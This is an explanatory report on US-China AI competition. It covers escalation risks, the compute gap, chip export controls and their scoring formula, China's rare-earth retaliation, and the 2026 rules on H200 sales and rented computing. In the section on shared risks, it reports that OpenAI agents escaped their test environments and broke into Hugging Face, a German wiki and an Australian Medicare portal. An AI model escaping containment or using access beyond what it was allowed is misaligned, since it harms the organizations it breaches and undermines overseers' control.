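# Artificial intelligence between the United States and China: escalation risks and joint governance

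## Why AI divides the United States and China, and why they talk about it

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), and each government treats the technology as a source of economic and military power. Washington restricts the sale of advanced computer chips to Chinese firms, and Beijing has responded by holding back rare earths, which are metals needed for magnets, electronics and weapons. China refines most of the world's rare earths. Yet the two governments also talk about the dangers of AI. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the first two meetings. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December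 at the G20 summit in Miami.

Most of the rivalry concerns general-purpose models, programs that answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Researchers call the most capable of them at a given time frontier models. Developing one takes an enormous amount of compute, or processing power, from data centers full of specialized chips. American firms design the best of these chips, so Washington can limit China's access through export controls, which require a government license before listed goods, software or services go to a foreign buyer. Military uses raise the stakes. China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defense, according to Brookings, a Washington research institute, and the Pentagon has the same interest.

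### How conflicts escalate

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, from trade measures up to armed force. It is deliberate when a government knows that the other side will see its action as escalation. In the tariff fight of 2025, the United States and China each responded to the other's tariffs with higher ones, until rates briefly reached triple digits, according to Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

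Inadvertent escalation happens when one side does something it does not expect the other to see as a serious escalation. In the autumn of 1950, American-led forces in Korea pushed north toward the Chinese border. Washington did not think Beijing would treat the advance as a cause for war, but China sent in a large army. Accidental escalation starts with an event that no leader ordered, such as a malfunction or a collision. In 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days while diplomats argued over an apology.

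A government can deter deliberate escalation with threats or avert it with concessions, but neither helps much when the cause is a misreading or a malfunction. In those cases, being able to give a quick, credible explanation of what happened helps more.

Misreadings often grow out of what the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe; the other responds in kind, and both can end up worse off although neither meant to attack. AI fits this pattern well. The American lab Anthropic sketches two versions of 2028. In one, tighter chip controls and a crackdown on the copying of American models have helped to give democracies a commanding lead. In the other, China's Communist Party competes near the frontier. A reader in Washington can take this as a defensive plan, while a reader in Beijing can take it as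 a plan to keep China permanently behind in a technology with military uses, which is a reason to build chips at home and keep a counter-threat ready. The dilemma is worse because defensive and offensive tools look alike. A model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or an intruder exploit them.

Supporters of controls can fairly reply that the security dilemma describes two states that mainly want to be safe. If one of them wants to dominate, restraint by the other helps it do so. Much of the policy debate is about which of these motives China and the United States each have.

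Even determined rivals share a risk when one side's failure would hurt both. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) describes the worry that a race will push governments and companies to cut corners on safety research. Failures can also cross borders. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) belonging to the American company OpenAI escaped their test environments, broke into the AI company Hugging Face, turned a German software wiki into a message board and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organizations of such activity. If one of these agents had entered a Chinese ministry's network, officials in Beijing would have had to work out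 whether the cause was a malfunction or an American intelligence operation, and they might not have believed it was a malfunction.

Governments can reduce that kind of danger without settling who is ahead. They can use confidence-building measures, such as advance notice or a hotline, which make misreading less likely without limiting weapons. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in 1963, during an arms race, and the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 is a measure of the same kind. Such measures are comparatively easy to agree on because neither side gives up any capability, but for the same reason they do little to slow a race.

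Officials speak guardedly in government talks because what they say can commit their governments. Unofficial talks, which bind no one, are called Track 2 when scholars and former officials meet, and Track 1.5 when serving officials join them. Camp and Bachman, writing for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, wanted more scientists and engineers in both kinds of meeting to identify the technical problems and possible solutions.

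### The balance of models and compute

American companies, above all Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines many tests into one index of capability, and every frontier model on it since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot release many of their best systems as open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run because the trained parameters are public.

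Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models changed during 2026. In April CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a widely watched ranking of text models and cost 40% less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as a sign that the American lead might have collapsed, though Anthropic had already released a stronger model, Fable 5, in June. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, also found K3 well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks such as writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws.

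Some of the disagreement over how far China trails the United States comes from how the gap is measured. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the difference in performance at about 3%, the lowest on record. In November, the analyst Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026) that American labs still led by six to nine months. The two figures are compatible, since developers may need several months to gain the last few points. Wang's estimate seems reasonable, though the gap is smaller on some tests and larger on others.

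The American advantage in compute is much larger, and Wang thinks it is growing. One cause is money. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings. Chinese developers also lack chips. Electricity is not the problem, at least for China, which by Wang's figures has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States.

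Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates China's shortage of computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye 2026), a study for Epoch AI, counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much heat they could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. It then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were installed, arriving at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. Together these have about as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, the American chip that analysts use as a common unit. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much.

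The 7% figure is uncertain. Cottier and Bye's 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, which would put the figure anywhere from about 3% to 12%. It also goes out of date quickly. By late November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed the Tennessee site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would lower Horinger's share to between 5% and 6%. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a fourth building there is expected to open in late December, which would bring the share back to 7%. Epoch AI calculated in June that the record for the largest site had doubled every seven months since 2024.

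Comparing single sites is useful because Epoch AI finds that more capacity in one place makes it easier to train more capable models. Cottier and Bye searched Chinese sites and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so the comparison uses one of the highest-capacity Chinese sites they found. The comparison also shows the chip problem, since one of Nvidia's recent B200 or B300 chips does the work of more than three 910Cs.

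However, comparing two data centers is a poor way to measure national strength. By August, Horinger had used only about 11% of the 910C chips Huawei had made available, so most were elsewhere. Several companies, including Anthropic and SpaceX's own AI arm, share Colossus 2. Wang points out that Chinese labs also rent or smuggle chips, which satellite images of Inner Mongolia won't show. The ratio depends heavily on what one compares. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compare the two chipmakers' output, while Parrack compares both countries and individual labs.

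| Comparison | American advantage in compute | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's output and Huawei's | about 25 to 1 | Somala and Bye |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | about 14 to 1 | Cottier and Bye |
| The United States and China as a whole | about 7 to 1, or 9 to 1 | Wang; Parrack |
| A leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart | about 3.5 to 1 | Parrack |

More compute does not translate directly into better models. China has stayed within months of the United States with a seventh or a ninth of its compute, which Wang attributes to better software and to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times as much compute as a rival may do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because some experiments do not run well in parallel. But compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run, in offices or in the armed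 forces, and Parrack expects the full ratio to apply there.

### AI among the other disputes

News accounts of the 2026 summits give a rough idea of where AI ranks among the issues between the United States and China. Four days before the September summit, top economic officials met in New York to prepare agreements on trade, AI and critical minerals. Al Jazeera put the tariff truce, which was about to expire, at the top of that agenda, followed closely by American pressure over rare-earth magnets. After the summit, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) led with the incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications before turning to the Board of Trade, a new joint body for selected trade questions. AI probably moved up because the leaders had something new to announce about it, though CBS reported no major breakthrough on any subject.

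AI slipped down the agenda again in Shenzhen. Trump's opening remarks, as Ng reports them, dealt with oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, Iran's nuclear ambitions, the trade balance and sales for American farmers. Xi talked about the relationship as a whole. The Chinese readout (a government's own summary of a meeting) mentioned cooperation on AI alongside drug control, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Nuclear arms were discussed in a separate session with Russian President Vladimir Putin. AI chips, however, appeared throughout the coverage as the main source of friction, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new American curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington as threats to the truce.

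So AI is one of the main causes of disputes between the United States and China, but it ranks behind trade as a subject for deals. Space in a news report is a crude measure of importance, because reporters write about what leaders announce. Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims and the United States arms, is not among the results these reports lead with, but it is still the most likely cause of a war between the two countries.

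A ranking also doesn't show how much AI has become part of the other disputes. The two governments argue about AI directly when they disagree over who may buy chips or copy models. But AI also matters to the dispute over Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. If commanders in a crisis over the island rely on software that picks targets in seconds, their leaders have less time to talk. AI is now part of the trade dispute too. After the November curbs, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures just as its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire.

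### Who handles AI in each capital

In Washington, the most visible official on AI and China is the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In a speech on November 10, he presented the new government dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "superintelligence", as a way to guard against shared risks and misunderstandings, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also told a television audience that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The Commerce Department writes and enforces export controls, and the Pentagon decides how American forces use AI. Since October 2026, the White House has also had an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

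These bodies do not always pursue the same aims. China Money Network reports that the Treasury and the State Department helped draft the November chip curbs, so the department that speaks for the dialogue also helped write the measure that strained it. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told the same outlet that officials in Beijing blame divisions inside the administration for the curbs and so put their hopes in Trump personally.

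Bessent's counterpart is Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads for China on trade and took part in the New York talks. The Commerce Ministry runs China's export controls, including those on minerals, and the Foreign Ministry conducts its diplomacy. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, vets chatbots before companies offer them to the public, which makes it the natural partner for any exchange on testing models. The People's Liberation Army is separate from these agencies and answers to the Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi chairs. Neither He Lifeng nor Bessent has authority over his country's military, so a binding promise about weapons would have to come from Xi and Trump themselves.

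## Chip export controls and China's rare-earth retaliation, 2022 to 2025

Between October 2022 and October 2025, the United States and China each restricted exports of goods that the other could not easily buy elsewhere. Each government described its rules as defensive, but by the autumn of 2025 they were threatening each other with measures that could have stopped factories on several continents.

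### The American rule of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, released its first broad rule on AI chips on October 7, 2022. Exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to China, which the bureau would normally refuse. The rule also covered chipmaking machines and required Americans to get a license to help Chinese factories make the most advanced chips.

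The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its 2022 controls mainly on military grounds. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) states that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and improve autonomous systems for radar and jamming. It also cites mass surveillance. The bureau argued that banning sales to the Chinese military alone would not have been enough because Beijing deliberately joins civilian and military research, and exporters often cannot tell who will end up using a product. The bureau put the rule into force before taking public comments, later explaining that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

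Under the rule, a foreign factory that uses certain American software or equipment to make a covered chip also needs a license to sell that chip to China. This applies to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's AI chips.

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it both scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing speed and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Connection speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips working together. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers two legal alternatives, the A800 and the H800, which were versions of its A100 and H100 with slower connections, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* recounts.

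### How the 2023 revision measures a chip

In October 2023 the bureau closed that gap, with effect from November 17. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that chips below the old limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. Officials had also learned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad. They therefore extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries, and they stopped counting connection speed. What remained was a score for processing speed, called total processing performance:

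**Total processing performance = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation**

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length offsets that advantage. The legal text counts a combined step of one multiplication and one addition as two operations. Manufacturers' datasheets do the same, so anyone can put the published speed straight into the formula.

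Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That speed is with sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the arithmetic, and the rule ignores such shortcuts. Without sparsity the chip is half as fast, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page, so its score is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast, so the score is the same (1,979 × 8 = 15,832).

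Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 revision. It performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368, or about 15% of the H100's.

A limit on the score alone would be easy to evade. A manufacturer could cut an H100 into four equal chips, each scoring 3,958, and sell four times as many. The bureau could have lowered the limit to 1,600, but according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that would have caught old data-center chips and gaming chips that the rule was not meant to cover. So the bureau added performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Cutting up an H100 leaves its density unchanged. Nvidia (2022) gives the H100's area as 814 square millimeters,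 so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. The H20, a version of the same chip with many of its processing units disabled, has a density of 2.9.

| Data-center chip | Score | Density | Rule for a sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any chip with a very high score | 4,800 or more | any | License, normally refused |
| Smaller but dense chip | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, normally refused |
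| Mid-range chip | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to the bureau, which has 25 days to object |
| Smaller mid-range chip | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to the bureau, which has 25 days to object |
| **H100** | **15,832** | **19.4** | License, normally refused |
| **H20** | **2,368** | **2.9** | None at first |

Nvidia clearly designed the H20 to fall just outside the rule's limits. The chip's performance score was 32 points too low for the mid-range category. The score was high enough for the smaller mid-range category, but the chip's performance density was too low. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* lists the same score and density.

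Yet the H20 was better than its score suggests. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) estimated in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that it would run trained language models over 20% faster than the H100. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20's memory delivers 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Training depends more on arithmetic, at which the H20 is much slower. The formula is a fair guide to a chip's value for training, but it leaves out memory, and running models has become a much larger part of AI companies' work.

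### China's controls on metals

On July 3, 2023, China's Commerce Ministry responded with its own controls, announcing that exporters would need licenses for gallium and germanium from August 1 under the Export Control Law of 2020. Manufacturers use gallium in radar and power electronics, and germanium in infrared lenses and optical fiber. China produces nearly all of the world's raw gallium. The ministry cited national security and denied targeting any particular country, but the announcement came nine months after the American chip rule and days after the Netherlands, under American pressure, tightened its own limits on exports of chipmaking machines.

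China's responses then came faster. In October 2023, three days after Washington released its revised chip rule, Beijing announced export licensing for some kinds of graphite. On December 2, 2024, the Commerce Department restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and added 140 companies to its Entity List, a register of firms that American suppliers need a license to serve. The next day China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

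On April 4, 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, China's commerce ministry began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them, again on grounds of national security. The requirement applied to buyers in every country, and approvals came slowly. In May, Ford had to close a Chicago plant for a week because it could not get enough magnets. The licenses gave Beijing a quick way to put pressure on Washington, because a lack of magnets can stop an assembly line within weeks, while a lack of AI chips slows a country's research over years.

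### The ban and release of the H20

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 in China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its connection speed, or a combination of the two. The scoring formula leaves out both speeds. According to Nvidia's stock-market filing (2025), officials were concerned that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. The Commerce Department also restricted AMD's comparable MI308, as Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Nvidia eventually lost $4.5 billion on unsold stock and purchase commitments, according to its quarterly results (2025). It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the notice.

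The ban lasted about three months. In July, the administration signaled that it might allow H20 sales as part of its trade truce with China, according to Fortune (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to China's release of rare-earth magnets. He also argued that selling China a weaker chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the U.S. government 15% of its revenue from these sales.

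Lutnick's argument about dependence is serious, and many in the chip industry share it. But it is hard to reconcile with the April warning about supercomputers, since the chip had not changed. Officials in Beijing could reasonably conclude that American security controls were negotiable and that magnets gave them leverage.

Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the chip contained hidden features for tracking or disabling it, which Nvidia denied. Few sales followed. In December, Trump agreed to let China buy the much stronger H200.

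### The confrontation of October 2025 and the Busan truce

On September 29, 2025, the bureau amended its regulations again, extending the restrictions on Entity List firms to any company in which such firms together hold at least half the shares. If one listed firm owns 30% of a supplier and another owns 25%, for example, this affiliates rule covers the supplier. The stated purpose was to stop listed firms from buying through subsidiaries. The rule took effect immediately and restricted thousands more companies, two weeks after the two governments had held trade talks in Madrid. China's Commerce Ministry treated it as a breach of the understanding the two sides had reached there.

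On October 9 the ministry announced rules that went much further than those of April. It added five more rare earths and, for the first time, claimed authority over goods made outside China. From December 1, a foreign manufacturer would need a Chinese license to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. This design closely resembled the American rule on foreign-made chips. The ministry would decide case by case whether to license rare earths for advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses. It justified the rules by saying that foreign companies had passed Chinese rare earths on to military users.

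Trump responded the next day by threatening an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on all critical software, both from November 1. He called China's announcements hostile. American stocks had their worst day since April. The threat came only 11 days after the affiliates rule.

The first step, the affiliates rule, looks like inadvertent escalation. The bureau presented it as a repair to an existing list, and there is little sign that officials expected such a large response. China's intentions are harder to judge. The ministry issued its detailed regulations only ten days later, so it had probably drafted them earlier and waited for an occasion to use them. Beijing may also have misjudged how other countries would react to a rule that applied to their manufacturers.

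Both governments then backed down quickly. Bessent and He Lifeng settled the outline of a deal in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and Trump and Xi confirmed it in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. China suspended the October 9 controls for a year, along with its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year, dropped the 100% tariff and halved the 20% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. China also promised to buy American soybeans. The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 and China's rare-earth licensing of April 2025 stayed in force.

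The most convincing explanation for the quick settlement is that each side could do the other serious harm. American carmakers and arms manufacturers could get many of the magnets they needed only from China. Chinese exporters stood to lose much of their largest national market, and Chinese industry still relied on American chip-design software and aircraft parts. It also helped that Trump wanted a successful summit and American farmers wanted their Chinese customers back, but those motives had already existed in September, when neither government was offering to suspend anything.

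This restraint may not last, because each government is using the pause to make itself less vulnerable. The Pentagon bought a stake in the American rare-earth producer MP Materials in July 2025, and China is spending heavily on its own chip industry. Whichever country succeeds first will have less to fear from another round of export restrictions.

So far the truce has held through extensions. On September 23, 2026, Bessent announced that it would run until January 10, 2027, two months past its original expiry, while the two sides explored a larger deal. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports his view that China was buying the promised 25 million tonnes of soybeans but too little of other farm goods. Washington extended its suspension of the affiliates rule to the same date, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates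 Rule* (2026). Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that on November 9 China also extended its suspension of controls on rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology.

The Shenzhen summit in November 2026 brought no change in tariffs, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026). Despite the dispute over American curbs on rented computing that month, China's Commerce Ministry extended its suspension of export restrictions on critical minerals to the United States until January 27, 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

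### Whether the chip controls worked

The evidence is clearest on chip supply. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reported that high-bandwidth memory had replaced processors as China's main bottleneck, which suggests that the American restriction on this memory in December 2024 was having an effect. Huawei's output was still far behind Nvidia's in 2026.

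Even Huawei's limited chip output depended partly on evading export controls. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million dies, the silicon cores of finished chips, from TSMC. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so these were enough for at most about a million chips.

Smugglers brought in finished chips as well. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington institute, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. The range is wide because little is known about the trade. If the central figure is right, smuggling gave Chinese labs a substantial supply of advanced chips, though far fewer than American companies were buying.

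DeepSeek's success is better evidence of where officials first set the limit than of what happens when Chinese labs cannot get good chips. Those who say the controls failed usually cite the quality of Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's R1, which was released in January 2025 and rivaled the best American systems at mathematics and programming. The company had trained V3, the model underneath R1, on only 2,048 H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 to fit the 2022 rule, and IFP points out that Chinese firms could buy it legally for nearly seven months before the bureau blocked it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo and had never been money.

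Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He argued that they had caused American companies to lose the Chinese market and had given Huawei customers and a reason to improve. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this view, but Huang is partly right. The controls did strengthen Beijing's resolve to do without American chips, but Beijing had been pursuing self-sufficiency in chips since at least 2015, so some of that effort would have happened anyway.

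A fair test of the controls compares China's position with what it would have been without them. Chinese companies bought $4.6 billion worth of a deliberately weakened chip in a single quarter, so they would presumably have bought many more of the full-strength ones. The controls have probably denied China a great deal of computing power and, to a lesser extent, delayed its model development. By 2026, Chinese models were still only months behind American ones.

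It is much less certain whether the controls achieved their stated military purpose. There is little public evidence on whether, or how much, a lack of chips has limited the People's Liberation Army, and many military uses do not need the largest models. For example, software that recognizes ships in satellite images can run on modest hardware.

### Do the controls make a war over Taiwan more likely?

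TSMC's factories in Taiwan make around nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips. Some analysts have long believed that this "silicon shield" protects the island, because a war would probably wreck the factories or cut them off from their suppliers, hurting China along with everyone else. Ben Thompson, an American technology analyst, and others argue that export controls weaken the shield, because China loses less when the factories stop if it cannot buy their best chips. The United States, which depends on the factories for nearly all of its AI chips, would lose far more. If Beijing also came to believe that AI would decide the balance of power, it might see destroying or blockading the factories as a way to close the gap with the United States.

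People who make this argument often compare the controls to the American oil embargo of 1941, which helped persuade Japan's leaders to go to war while they still had fuel. The comparison is useful, but it also shows a weakness in the argument, because waiting hurts China much less than it hurt Japan. Japan was using up a fixed reserve and had perhaps two years left. China's existing chips still work, its own production is growing, and its labs are months behind rather than shut out.

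Critics of the argument also doubt that chips strongly influence Beijing's decisions about Taiwan. China's claim to the island is decades older than TSMC, and its leaders treat it as a matter of national unity. The difficulty of an invasion, the chance of war with the United States and the economic damage seem to deter them. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would cut China's output by about a sixth in the first year. Most of that loss would occur with or without chip controls, which cover only a small part of what Taiwan sells. Chinese factories still depend on Taiwan's ordinary chips for phones, cars and appliances.

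Another reply is that the controls make war less likely by slowing China's military modernization. The bureau reasoned this way in 2022, but the argument is weakened because the military effect is not well established. Others point out that China could not gain the technology by capturing the factories, because TSMC relies on foreign machines, materials and engineers to run them. That makes invading to obtain chips unattractive, but it would not deter a government that only wants to deny them to its rival.

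The controls probably add a little to the risk of war at present, since they remove one deterrent to attacking, though several larger ones remain. The risk would grow if Chinese leaders became convinced that an American lead in AI was about to become permanent and that it depended on Taiwan's factories. Controls that succeeded completely might convince them of this, but controls that leave China a few months behind give them little reason to believe it.

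## Chip sales, rented computing and model copying in 2026

The Busan truce left the main American chip rules in force. During 2026, a year when Trump and Xi met three times, Washington loosened the rules for one powerful Nvidia chip, tightened them for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and accused Chinese labs of copying American models. These disputes are connected because a lab that cannot buy enough chips can try to rent them, and it needs less computing if it can train on a better model's answers.

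### Licensed sales of the H200

The H200 has the same processor as Nvidia's H100, with more and faster memory. Its score under the 2023 formula is therefore also 15,832, nearly seven times that of the H20. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for the H200 and its equivalents, and it now considers each application individually if the seller meets extra security requirements. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that chips bound for China, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, must first enter the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff on them.

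Bessent said on November 20 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a license, according to AsiaOne. That excludes Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, which includes the B200 and B300.

Washington approved far more chips than Chinese companies received. According to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), a House committee found that by May 11 the Commerce Department had cleared 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties. That was about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, three companies that the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. But in mid-July Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that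 there had been only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers, who he said were trying to build their own chip industry. But the shortage seems to have come mainly from Beijing, since Nvidia and AMD would hardly have applied to sell 3.4 million chips without interested customers. In August China let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case import licenses. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne reports that by November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had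 withheld approval for large-scale imports.

The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips may be too high. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on October 25, and Kessler's testimony suggests that it had sold little before then. If that money had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price. The figure could still be right if Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the sales.

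Beijing says it wants to depend less on American technology. Rationing the H200 keeps customers for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, while the tens of thousands of chips Beijing has let in relieve the worst shortages at the largest companies. Chinese officials also had reason to doubt that the supply would last, since Washington had banned the H20 and then allowed its sale again within about three months in 2025.

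On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, American controls mostly depended on where a chip was sent and who owned it. A supplier needed a license to send an advanced chip to China, or to a company headquartered there, wherever that company operated. But a Malaysian or Singaporean company could buy the same chip, install it in a local data center and rent out its computing time. A Chinese lab could then send its code and data over the internet and get back a trained model, without the chip entering China or belonging to a Chinese company. Renting also gave Chinese labs access to Blackwell chips, which they could not buy at all.

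The new rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, in any country, that provides a "significant" volume of computing to Chinese companies. The rule also covers customers from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, and it classifies subsidiaries by the country of their ultimate parent company.

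"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, scored with the 2023 formula and summed over all the chips that serve such customers. Data centers that work together as one system count as one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores 15,832, so the limit is about 758 chips, which is small for AI training. DeepSeek's V3 would have needed 2.7 times as much processing performance, since the H800 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed.

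| Group of chips | Combined score | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s or H200s | 12 million | 1 |
| The 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek's V3 | 32 million | 2.7 |
| 10,000 H200s, about what several Chinese internet companies each obtained | 158 million | 13 |
| The 75,000 chips approved for Alibaba, if all were H200s | 1,187 million | 99 |

The last row is in tension with the rule, because the Commerce Department was prepared to let Alibaba own about 99 times as much computing as it now considers significant when a Chinese company rents it. The two policies don't strictly contradict each other, since the limit only triggers a case-by-case review and the chips for rent abroad are often newer than the H200. Rented chips have one advantage for Washington, which can press the owner to cut off a tenant but has no practical way to recover a chip already in China.

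Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face future export restrictions. An operator that bought its chips to serve other customers and later switches to Chinese customers also needs a license. The rule exempts recommendation systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

The rule also addresses smuggling. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers likely places for diversion. Chips for an American company are exempt if the exporter files reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The bureau also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that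 the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and that was never enforced.

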